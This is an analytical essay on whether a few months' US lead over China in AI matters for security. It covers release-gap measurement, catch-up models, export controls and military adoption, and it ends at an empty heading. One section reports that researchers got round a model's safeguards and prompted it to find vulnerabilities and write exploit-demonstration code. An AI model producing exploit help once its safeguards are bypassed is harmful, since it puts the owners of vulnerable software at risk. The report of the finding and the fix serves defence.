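# Does a Few Months' Lead in AI Matter for National Security? How to Judge a Release Gap

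## What it means to say that a few months' lead matters

In AI policy, a lead is the time by which one country's or company's best AI models are ahead of a rival's. Since early 2025, current and former American officials have estimated the United States' lead over China at three to nine months. They treat it as a matter of national security because they think whoever has the more capable model first can use it for espionage, cyber operations, weapons or research before the rival has one. People who agree on the length of the lead often disagree about whether it is long enough to matter.

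David Sacks, an investor who advised the White House on AI until earlier in 2026, argued on television that June against "an FDA for AI", an agency that would approve models before release much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. "We're only six to nine months ahead of China," he said, according to Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*. "So really, every month counts."

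Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, gave nearly the same figure at Harvard in October 2026. He said the American lead "nets out to probably somewhere in the order of six months or so", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), and credited most of it to America's better access to advanced chips. But he and Sacks drew different policy conclusions from their similar estimates. Sacks inferred that Washington should keep out of the way, while Sullivan asked for guardrails and warned of a race in which neither country takes the safety steps it should.

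The argument against both men is that armed forces take years to absorb what laboratories release in months. A defence ministry has to buy a model, test it, clear it for secret networks, connect it to its own data and train people to rely on it. The Pentagon's AI strategy aims to shorten this delay. If this work takes three years, a rival whose model arrives six months later can catch up by being slightly better organised.

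R. David Edelman, a former technology adviser to President Obama, makes the economic version of this argument in Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026). "It's the diffusion of AI where the power actually lies," he says, and he has heard estimates of the lead that run from three months to 18. He still wants the United States at the frontier, and he makes an exception for some narrow security uses that he thinks are important. Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, disagrees that adoption is slow. It writes in *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China, that a regime with a new capability in targeting, hacking or drone swarms can field it "in weeks, not years". The evidence it gives there, the Chinese military's purchases of DeepSeek models, shows adoption but not its speed.

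### Four terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models in existence at a given date, so a model can stop being one without changing. A *model generation* is a new set of AI models clearly more capable than the developer's previous set. The *release gap* is the time between one side's release of a model and the other side's release of one equally capable. Sacks estimated this gap in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race* reports that he judged R1 comparable to OpenAI's o1, released about four months earlier, and put the American lead at three to six months. TrendForce's *China Just 3-6 Months Behind US in AI Models*, citing Reuters, reports that when he later repeated the figure, the White House explained that he meant only models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind.

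An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Edelman compares a closed model to a restaurant and an open one to a recipe. For governments, the practical difference is that a developer can switch off a closed model, which runs on computers the developer controls, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

### Decisions that turn on the answer

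A company that holds back a finished model for more testing spends some of its lead, and so does a government that asks it to. President Trump gave this as his reason on 21 May 2026, when he called off the signing of an order on government review of new models. He did not want to "get in the way of that lead", he told reporters, as Fortune's *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026) reports. (There may have been a humbler reason as well: some of the people who spoke to Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said that several chief executives could not make the ceremony.)

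He signed a version twelve days later. The shelved draft had proposed a 90-day window for government access, and the signed order cut it to 30 days, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished 17 months* (2026). By Sacks's figure of six to nine months, 90 days would be a third to a half of the lead, and 30 days would be a ninth to a sixth.

Those fractions overstate the loss, though. Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may volunteer a model to the government up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The arrangement covers only models whose hacking ability crosses a classified threshold, which the director of the National Security Agency applies, and the order expressly rules out a mandatory licence. A review may therefore delay the public's access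 while giving the government earlier access, and developers can keep training their next model in the meantime. The 30 days may reasonably count as a loss to someone worried about commercial competition, but could be a gain to someone worried about the military balance. Outsiders can't easily check how long reviews take in practice, because the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

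A pause in training is different, because it delays the next model for everyone on the leader's side, including the military and intelligence agencies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down, and Trump has dismissed such calls as coming from "negative forces", according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Those who resist a slowdown fear, as the careers charity 80,000 Hours explains, that if the United States slowed and China did not, an authoritarian government could build the most powerful technology in history. Yet a lead can also make caution easier. Anthropic argues in its essay that when developers are neck and neck, they feel more pressure to skip precautions and governments become reluctant to impose them. On that argument, part of the value of a lead is that the leader can use some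 of it to take precautions.

Export controls could extend the American lead by slowing Chinese developers. Anthropic wants tighter controls on chips, along with measures to stop Chinese developers from training their models on the outputs of American ones, and thinks the two could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. Yet Sacks, who claims that every month counts, pushed while in office to loosen restrictions on foreign sales by the chip designer Nvidia, according to 80,000 Hours. It also cites a New York Times finding that he held stakes in 449 AI-related companies. Sacks says that ethics officials approved his position. His motives don't determine whether his claim is right, but the claim should apply to chip sales as well as safety reviews. If a month's lead is too important to lose to a safety review, it is also too important to lose by selling chips.

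### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Governments can also apply export controls to a model itself, as the United States did in June 2026. That episode showed how much a delay matters, or at least made everyone involved say how much they thought it mattered.

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, went to the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Three days later the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before any foreign person, inside or outside the United States, could use either version, as News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports. The order even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable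 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for just under 19 days. That is 7 to 10 per cent of the lead Sacks had claimed earlier in June.

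The order was triggered by a report from Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards. They prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code to show how an attacker could exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the company checked the report, less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. If so, the order did not stop a hostile foreigner from getting the results of this technique, because a Chinese company's model already supplied them. But Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, which covers only one technique and not everything a user might have got out of Fable 5 with its safeguards down.

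The government defended the decision only briefly in public. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that it rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He also said that no interagency review had taken place and the law did not require one, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

Kessler pointed to the risk of letting the model spread, while Anthropic said that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Technology executives and investors complained that Washington was giving Chinese developers extra time, according to Recently Heard's *Anthropic Says Trump Admin Has Lifted Export Controls On Claude Fable 5*, a repost of a CNBC report. They could point to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that drew wide praise during the suspension for matching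 Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable Anthropic model than Fable 5, at carrying out tasks on its own. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, said in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that Chinese military hackers were probably "laughing hilariously" at the Americans for cutting one another off.

None of these people quantify the harm, in months or otherwise. Neither Kessler's testimony, as S&P Global reported it, nor Anthropic's account identifies an attack that the suspension prevented or a Chinese model that came out sooner because of it. Claims that the suspension helped or hurt security therefore remain assertions.

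Some consequences are easier to see. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocks more harmless programming requests than before. The company also promised the government expanded early access to future models. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, at the administration's request, first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only as a preview for partners officials had approved. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they decline the voluntary review, so the review is less voluntary than the text of the order suggests.

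The government and its critics both assumed that a few weeks mattered. The government thought that keeping the model from foreigners for that long was worth a great deal of disruption, and the critics thought that losing it for that long helped China.

### Three things "matters" can mean

A lead can matter because it changes a result. For example, an attack succeeds that would otherwise have failed, or a country wins a war it would otherwise have lost. Such a lead is usually called *decisive*, a term that doesn't cover leads that change only a result's cost or date.

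A lead can also leave the outcome unchanged but bring it about sooner or with fewer resources. The same side still wins, but earlier or with fewer losses, or an agency reads the same intercepted messages with half the staff. This benefit is sometimes large, but saying that a lead does this is a much weaker claim than saying that it changes the outcome.

A lead can also change the long-run balance, so that one side remains stronger even after the other has a model as good as the one that created the lead.

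One case from Anthropic's essay shows how these claims differ. Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, went to selected partners in April 2026, and Firefox used it to fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. On its face this is a change of date, since many of those bugs would eventually have been fixed anyway. It is a change of result only if someone would have found one of the bugs in the meantime and used it to do serious damage. It changes the long-run balance only if defenders stay better off even after attackers have equally good models. In the essay's reverse scenario, a Chinese laboratory reaches this capability first, and Beijing could use it to get further into American infrastructure. That would give Beijing an opportunity, but it might not gain anything it could not get otherwise.

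Arguments about leads often go wrong by relying on a weak claim where they need a stronger one. "Every month counts" is almost trivially true if it means that getting a tool earlier saves somebody some trouble. But Sacks offered it as a reason to forgo a safety regime. To justify that, he needs one of the stronger claims, or at least a saving large enough to outweigh the harm the regime would prevent.

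### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case that a lead of a few months matters runs as follows.

1. The lead is real.
2. It reaches use before the rival's equivalent does.
3. An occasion arises in that interval on which the difference changes the result.
4. The rival cannot copy or counter it in time.
5. The effect outlasts the interval.

The first premise, about capability, can be true for one task and false for another. If Anthropic's tests are right, Fable 5 had no lead in the behaviour it was suspended for, though it may have had one elsewhere.

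The slowness of armies bears on the second. The relevant interval runs from the day one side can use a capability to the day the other side can, and release dates are only a guide to it. Fable 5, for example, was released on 9 June, but its suspension prevented most of that month's use. Use can also begin before release, by the developer or, under the June order, by the government.

People tend to leave out the third premise, that an occasion on which the better model would be decisive must arise while the lead lasts. If such occasions came at random, λ times a year on average, the chance of at least one during a lead of *t* years would be 1 − e^(−λ*t*). At an invented rate of one a decade, the chance would be about 7 per cent for a nine-month lead and less than 1 per cent for any single month. Even that small chance might justify a good deal of effort if the stakes were a war, but it is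 not an assurance that every month counts. Real adversaries do not act at random. A leader who expects the advantage to expire may pick a fight while it lasts, and a rival who knows this may avoid confrontation, so the true chance could be higher or lower than this estimate.

The fourth premise fails if the rival trains a comparable model quickly, steals one, or finds an easy countermeasure that does not require one, such as taking the vulnerable system offline. It differs from the second premise because a rival can reduce the effect of a capability it does not have.

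The claim that a lead changes a *result* requires all of the first four premises to hold. If each has a 70% chance of holding given that the earlier ones do, the chance that all four hold is about one in four (0.7⁴ ≈ 0.24). The probabilities need to be conditional because the premises tend to hold or fail together. A very large lead, for example, is both easier to put to use in time and harder to counter.

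The claim about *cost or date* requires weaker premises. It still needs the first two, but instead of the third it needs only some occasion to use the model, which any working intelligence agency has every day. Instead of the fourth, it needs only that the rival does not cancel the saving before anyone benefits from it.

Neither claim needs the fifth premise, that the effect of the lead lasts after the rival catches up. A bank that patched its systems in time has kept its money, even if attacker and defender are level again a month later. Only the claim about the *long-run balance* needs the fifth premise, and it needs the other four as well, though the occasion may be something as ordinary as a research programme or an export contract. The best-known mechanism for a lasting effect is one that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, described in 2024: AI systems take over AI research,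 and a lead of months compounds. Without some mechanism of that kind, the advantage of being first is temporary. Anthropic insists on staying ahead, but in its essay it objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. If there is no such line, arriving first is not enough to establish the fifth premise, and anyone who asserts it has to show what keeps the gap from closing.

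## How long the lead is and how it is measured

The first of the five premises, that the lead is real, is harder to check than it looks because people count the months differently. An analyst can honestly report a lead of either five or eleven months from the same test results for the same two countries.

*Calendar lag* is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. Anyone with old test scores can estimate it. The *capability gap* is the difference between leader and follower on a single date, measured in points on a scale rather than in months. *Catch-up time* is how long the follower would take to draw level if the leader stopped improving. Nobody can look this up in past records, because neither country has stopped.

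A general needs to know the capability gap on a task to judge whether his side can do something today that the enemy can't. A regulator deciding how long the country can safely pause needs to know the catch-up time. Press reports usually give something like the calendar lag, and readers then use it for both purposes.

### The same lag with a wider gap

Suppose a leader starts at 100 points on a test, gains one point a month for a year, and then gains two points a month because its methods have improved. The follower reaches each score six months after the leader. If the leader stopped, the follower would have nobody to learn from and would gain only one point a month.

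| Month | Leader | Follower | Calendar lag | Capability gap | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 112 | 106 | 6 months | 6 points | 6 months |
| 18 | 124 | 112 | 6 months | 12 points | 12 months |
| 24 | 136 | 124 | 6 months | 12 points | 12 months |

Between month 12 and month 24, the gap doubled, and so did the length of time the leader could stop without losing its lead. The calendar lag stayed the same, so someone who followed only that measure would report no change.

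Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into its Capabilities Index and finds that the best score has grown about 90 per cent faster since April 2024 than before. If that pace has held, a seven-month lag now covers nearly twice as many points as it did in 2023.

### Why catch-up can take longer than the lag

The table assumes that the follower loses half its speed once it has nobody to follow. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) derives a similar slowdown from a model with two sources of progress. The follower's own research adds *a* points a month. The follower also gains from *drafting*, a cycling term used here for everything it gets from the leader's earlier work (Gan calls this diffusion). Drafting closes a share *d* of the remaining gap each month, so it adds *dG* points when the gap is *G*.

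Now let the leader halt when the gap is G₀. From then on the gap shrinks by *a* + *dG* points a month. The follower's own research removes the same number of points every month, while drafting removes less and less, because there is less left to copy. A gap that shrinks by this rule follows the curve

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) × e^(−dt) − a/d.

The follower draws level when G(t) is zero. Setting it to zero and rearranging gives e^(dT) = 1 + dG₀/a. The last term compares drafting with own research at the moment of the halt, and Gan calls it *u*. The catch-up time is therefore

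T = ln(1 + u)/d, with u = dG₀/a.

To compare this with the lead as people usually state it, Gan takes a follower that was keeping pace before the halt. It was covering ground at its full speed, *a* + *d*G₀, so its raw lead (the leader's head start in months) was G₀/(a + dG₀). Since a + dG₀ equals a(1 + u), dividing the catch-up time by the raw lead leaves

T/raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u)/u.

Without drafting, *u* is zero and the ratio is one, so a leader six months ahead could stop for six months. The ratio increases without limit as the follower depends more on drafting.

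Gan's main case has a six-month lead and a twelve-month catch-up, so the ratio is two. This requires a *u* of about 3.9, which means that drafting supplies u/(1 + u), or about 80 per cent, of the follower's progress when the leader stops. If the gap is six points, the follower is moving at one point a month at that time, with 0.8 from drafting and 0.2 from its own research. It closes about four of the six points in the first six months after the leader stops. The last two take another six months because its progress slows to 0.2 points a month by the end.

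These inputs are judgments from a scenario, not measurements. Gan takes them from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly twelve. The 80 per cent follows from those two numbers, so it is only as reliable as they are. With the same twelve-month catch-up, a four-month lead would imply that drafting supplies 94 per cent of the follower's progress, and an eight-month lead would imply 58 per cent. The 80 per cent is not evidence that catching up would take a year, because the calculation already assumes a twelve-month catch-up.

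The formula does show that, before slowing down, a leader would need to know how much of the follower's progress depends on drafting. If the leader in the example above halved its speed instead of stopping, its six-point gap would shrink towards about 2.2 points and stay there. The follower would never overtake as long as the leader moved at least as fast as the follower could through its own research alone, which here is a fifth of the leader's former speed. That result is much less reassuring if the follower depends on drafting for less than four-fifths of its progress.

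Gan's fuller model also lets the follower's computing power grow, which can change the catch-up time even if the capability gap stays the same. If both countries paused while their stocks of chips kept growing, a follower that broke the agreement on the first day would need 12 months to catch up. It would need 8.6 months if it broke the agreement after a year, and 5.7 months if it did so after two. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months without any drafting, which is less than its lag. So a government can't judge from a six-month lag alone whether it could safely pause for four months or for twelve.

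### How Epoch counts the months

Other writers use Epoch's comparison of the United States and China more often than any other estimate of the lead. The comparison relies on an index that combines results from a set of tests, though not every model has taken every test. A statistical procedure estimates how hard each test is and how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, then finds the single capability score that best fits each model's results.

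For each day from 2023 to the end of 2025, Epoch AI then takes the best Chinese model available and measures how long it has been since the best American model scored no higher. It counts scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag averaged seven months. It was never shorter than four months, and it peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

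The average looks more precise than the individual scores. DeepSeek's December 2025 model, V3.2, scored 144.6, with an error range of 141 to 147. The best American score rose about seven points from April to November 2025, or roughly a point a month. At that rate, an error of three points in either direction corresponds to about three months.

The rule for deciding when two models are equal matters almost as much. In a separate comparison covering January to May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models trail the best models of any kind. This roughly compares China with the United States, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed. The average lag was four months when Epoch counted an open model as equal unless the older model was clearly better, allowing for statistical error, and six months when it required the open model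 to score higher. The capability gap over the same period averaged eight points, which would take about eight months to cover at a point a month, so the stricter rule seems to give the more realistic lag.

### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

The American government makes its own estimates through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026).

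CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber operations, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the nine were not public, so a developer could not easily have trained its model on their questions. CAISI chose the benchmarks before it saw any results, gave the five fields equal weight, and controlled how much computation each model could use on a task.

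To combine the results it used item response theory, a method from educational testing. Every model *i* has an ability θᵢ, every task *j* has a difficulty bⱼ, and the chance that the model solves the task depends only on the difference:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results at once. CAISI then rescaled the abilities so that each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

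That difference is a capability gap. To estimate the lag in time, CAISI plotted 35 models by date, fitted a trend line to each country's best models, and found the American line roughly eight months ahead. Consistent with that estimate, DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

The overall figure is eight months, but the gap varies widely between fields. In mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro nearly matched the American model GPT-5.5, scoring 96 or 97 per cent on three contests where GPT-5.5 scored between 96 and 100. DeepSeek was much further behind on a private test of translating software between programming languages, where it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78, and on a test of abstract reasoning, where it scored 46 to GPT-5.5's 79.

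### Widening, steady or closing

CAISI's chart shows a widening gap between the two countries' trend lines. The Decoder's news report on the evaluation, *China is falling behind in the AI race*, put that chart next to one from the company Artificial Analysis, whose index shows a fairly steady gap. The Decoder also said that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

The two charts can disagree even if both were made honestly. If the follower stays eight months behind while progress speeds up, the gap in points widens, as in the table above. CAISI's statement that the American lead tends to be about eight months does not mean the lag is growing. The Artificial Analysis index also stops at 100, which makes differences harder to see near the top, whereas CAISI's scale has no upper limit.

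A few weeks later, the debate shifted to whether China had caught up altogether. Axios reported in June that, according to Stanford's AI Index, Chinese models had largely erased the American advantage over the past year. In July the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at building the visible part of websites in tests by the evaluator Arena.

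According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6 per cent in June, down from 9 per cent in May and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the preceding year. A percentage of a test score is a poor unit for a lead because it depends on where the scale starts. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model on Epoch's index scored about 6 per cent less than the best American one. Subtracting 100 from every score would raise that shortfall to 16 per cent without changing anything about the models.

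Estimates of the lead in months moved much less. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that had drawn such praise in June, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) computed a preliminary score for Kimi K3 on Epoch's index. It fell between the scores of two American models that were 4.4 and 5.3 months old.

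The same post explains how a five-month lead can also be an eleven-month lead. Calendar lag measures how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, so anything the leader has built since doesn't affect it. Claude Mythos Preview, released in April, had an estimated score of 161, while Kimi K3 had 155.5. Because Kimi K3 was well below Mythos, Mythos had no effect on its calendar lag. But anyone worried about Mythos wants to know how long China will take to release a model as good, which is the release gap. By extending the Chinese trend line, scaling01 estimated that this would happen in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos came out. The trends of the two fastest-improving Chinese companies gave a gap of a little under nine months.

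Those figures are forecasts, and the trends behind them may not hold, but the longer one is the right one for most security arguments, because an official deciding whether to release or restrict a new model needs to know how long its capabilities will remain exclusive. Mythos also shows the risk of using the lag as a forecast. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts Chinese models six and a half months behind and concludes that today's worries about the best American AI will apply to China's in about six months. Yet more than half a year after Mythos's release, it still predicted a Chinese equivalent "within months".

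### What throws the estimates off

Most published estimates date a model by its release. That makes the lead look shorter than it is if the leader keeps finished models to itself for longer than the follower does. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead on the grounds that American companies often hold their best models back for months, while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out. That is a personal estimate, and it depends on how well outsiders can tell what Chinese companies have not yet released. In the late 1950s, Americans had a similar lack of information about Soviet missiles and believed in a "missile gap" that did not exist. An unreleased model also helps only those who can use it, so the extra two months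 don't help an army that must wait for the release.

Developers' own scores make the follower look closer to the leader. By DeepSeek's figures, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, but CAISI's tests showed a gap of eight months. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on one science test, and the difference arose on tests that DeepSeek had not reported, so DeepSeek need not have made anything up. American companies also choose tests that flatter their models, but Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, perhaps because open-weight developers have worked harder to raise their scores on public tests.

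The choice of tests can push an estimate either way. Moonshot published 35 results for Kimi K3, which beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 came from tests of vision or agent tasks, and none came from tests of hacking, biology or very long documents. On Artificial Analysis' index, where agent tasks and short programming problems carry 58 per cent of the weight, scaling01 found Kimi K3 only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind, compared with four or five months on Epoch's index. Tests on which both sides score nearly full marks, like CAISI's mathematics contests, make any gap look small. Estimates based on narrow evidence are noisy, such as CAISI's preliminary figure for Kimi K3's hacking ability, which rested on one benchmark of 41 tasks.

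The uneven timing of model releases can also bias an estimate in either direction. Between Chinese releases, the calendar lag grows by a day every day, then drops suddenly with the next release. An estimate made in the week of a big Chinese release, when journalists are most likely to ask for one, catches the lag at its lowest. The lag can also look too large when one American model stays in first place for a long time. Epoch AI finds that GPT-4 led its index for roughly a year, while no later model has led for much more than three months. A Chinese model two points short of GPT-4 in early 2024 would have counted as nearly a year behind, even though the best American models had hardly improved in that year. The 14-month maximum in Epoch's series comes from this period and reflects GPT-4's long time in first place more than Chinese weakness.

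Most of these comparisons ignore the cost of each task, which overstates the lead on work that both sides' models can do. Bloomberg Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI gave seven models the same instructions for building a fictional coffee shop's website, and most of them produced a fully working site, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). The Chinese model Kimi K3 cost $11.91, while the American model Fable 5 cost $48.99. American models can also be the cheaper option, however, and OpenAI's budget model, GPT-5.6 Luna, cost only $4.35. When CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a small OpenAI model of similar ability, the Chinese model was cheaper on five of seven tests but cost up to 41 per cent more on the other two.

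Price also does not measure how much hardware a model needs. Kimi K3 is very large and, according to the blogger scaling01, generally reasons less efficiently than its American rivals. Scaling01 argues that in a war, the important measure would be how many copies a country could run on the chips it had. By that measure, a comparison that ignored hardware needs would understate the American lead.

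### The estimates of late 2026

Two figures published in late 2026 look contradictory but mostly aren't. On 9 October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from China's state press, gave a performance gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Seven weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65 points on Artificial Analysis' index and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, a shortfall of 28 per cent. American companies had released stronger models between the two reports, Artificial Analysis had changed its tests, and the two percentages may not refer to the same scale, so the larger figure does not show that Chinese models got worse.

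Estimates of the lead in months are close. Jake Sullivan put it at about six in October. Tom's Hardware cites Mozilla's September estimate of three to six months for open-weight models, and Epoch's estimate of six to seven months, which compared the Chinese GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. ChinaTalk and 80,000 Hours, writing at about the same time as Tom's Hardware, also give six to seven months. Tom's Hardware adds that Fable 5.2 has probably widened the gap. A new release by the leader widens the gap in points by definition, but it doesn't change the lag in calendar time.

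This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of these figures may come from one measurement. ChinaTalk takes its figure from Epoch's average, and 80,000 Hours' description of "dozens of AI tests" would also fit Epoch's index. CAISI's work is the main independent check. Its two overall results for 2026 were eight months in the spring and six in the summer, one above and one below the figure the other sources give.

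Tom's Hardware also gave a projected lag of "up to nine months", which assumes that tighter controls on rented chips and new defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers down. At the end of November, nobody had yet measured such a lag. ChinaTalk also arrives at nine months, by adding its own estimate of two months for unreleased models to Epoch's seven. It thinks China would be 13 to 14 months behind without any drafting. "Nine months" may therefore mean either the lead the United States already has in its laboratories or the lead it might have in publicly released models next year if its export controls work.

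The best-supported figure for the calendar lag in general ability between released models at the end of 2026 is six to seven months, give or take a few months. This satisfies the first premise for claims about AI in general, but most military claims concern a particular task and need a figure for that task.

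## How long it takes to put a model to military use

The six or seven months by which American models lead Chinese ones lie between release dates. The second premise, that the lead reaches use before the rival's equivalent does, also depends on how long each army takes to adopt a model. *Adoption lag* is the time from a model's release to its routine use by an organisation. *Fielding lead* is how much earlier one side has a capability in use, as opposed to released. A short sum connects them:

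fielding lead = release gap + (rival's adoption lag − own adoption lag).

Suppose a country releases a model six months before its rival releases an equal one, but takes 18 months to bring it into routine military use, while the rival takes nine. The rival's forces begin using their model 15 months after the first release, three months before the first country's forces do. The first country's fielding lead is therefore 6 + (9 − 18) = −3 months.

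In practice nobody knows either lag beforehand. Suppose both sides take equally long on average, but each side's lag varies independently around that average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of six months. (About two times in three, a lag then falls within six months of the average.) The difference between the two lags has a standard deviation of √(6² + 6²), or about 8.5 months. The leader fields first unless its own lag exceeds the rival's by more than the release gap *g*, so

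chance of fielding first = Φ(g/8.5),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. A six-month gap gives the leader about a 76 per cent chance and a two-month gap about 59 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for no gap at all. A leader who starts six months ahead and spends one month on a safety review would lose about four percentage points.

The same obstacles may hold up both armies. Their lags would then rise and fall together, and the release gap would matter more. With a correlation of 0.5 between the lags, the six-month gap gives an 84 per cent chance.

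### Money and organisation

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz tried to explain why some armed forces adopt an innovation quickly and others never manage to. Under his adoption-capacity theory, adoption depends on how much money and organisational change the innovation requires. He measures the money by the price of each unit, which is lower if civilian industry already makes the underlying technology. To use the innovation well, a force may also have to change its structure, training and idea of its job. Horowitz expects a force to make these changes more easily if it is young, spends money on experiments and defines its purpose broadly.

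Who benefits from a military innovation depends on how much money and reorganisation it requires. If it is expensive but fits existing habits, the inventor keeps its advantage until rich countries have paid to copy it. If it is cheap but upsets existing habits, newcomers can overtake established powers. Suicide bombing costs little, for example, but long-established groups such as the Provisional IRA did not adopt it, while newer groups did. Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganisation. Britain had the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the American and Japanese navies learned to build a fleet around carriers.

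On this theory, a chatbot for office work should spread through an army fast, because companies already sell it and few jobs have to change. Handing part of a headquarters' planning to software should take much longer, and the better-organised army should benefit most, regardless of who released the model first. Horowitz also concluded, in a 2018 article on AI in the *Texas National Security Review*, that the more military AI draws on commercial technology, the faster it spreads and the less the first mover gains.

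The tank is a useful test of the theory because it is not one of the book's four main cases. Britain sent tanks into battle on the Somme in September 1916, 18 months before Germany first used a tank of its own design. Germany built only about twenty of these before the war ended, and the Treaty of Versailles then banned it from having any. Yet in May 1940 German armoured divisions crossed the Meuse at Sedan and reached the Channel a week later. France and Britain together had more tanks than Germany, and many French tanks had thicker armour and heavier guns. But the Germans had grouped their tanks with motorised infantry, artillery and engineers and given them radios, so commanders could exploit a breakthrough within hours. France had spread many of its tanks among the infantry.

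Horowitz's theory fits this account well, but several historians would dispute the account. Karl-Heinz Frieser argues in *The Blitzkrieg Legend* that the German army had no settled doctrine of winning campaigns with tanks. Only ten of its more than one hundred divisions in the west were armoured, and their commanders got as far as they did partly by exceeding their orders. In his view, the Germans worked out much of their reorganisation after the event. Ernest May, in *Strange Victory*, puts more weight on the failure of French intelligence to detect the thrust through the Ardennes while the best Allied troops were moving into Belgium. If the Allies had deployed differently, the same panzer divisions might have failed.

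J. P. Harris disputes the British half of the story in *Men, Ideas and Tanks*. The picture of cavalry-loving generals who wasted a British invention comes largely from J. F. C. Fuller and Basil Liddell Hart, who campaigned for armoured forces and had grudges. The army did experiment with a mechanised force in 1927. But until 1939 British governments did not intend to send a large army to the Continent, so they limited the army's funding. If Harris is right, Britain could have adopted the tank more fully but chose to spend its money elsewhere.

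By 1940, 24 years after Britain first used tanks, every large army had them, and hardly any part of a 1916 tank would have been useful in a new one. The case shows that Britain's early start gave it no lasting advantage, and that an army with fewer tanks could get more out of them. It can't show that a better-organised rival overcame a short lead, because Britain's lead had ended two decades earlier. The theory is more useful for estimating which military tasks will have long adoption lags than for predicting who will win.

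### The Pentagon's 30-day target

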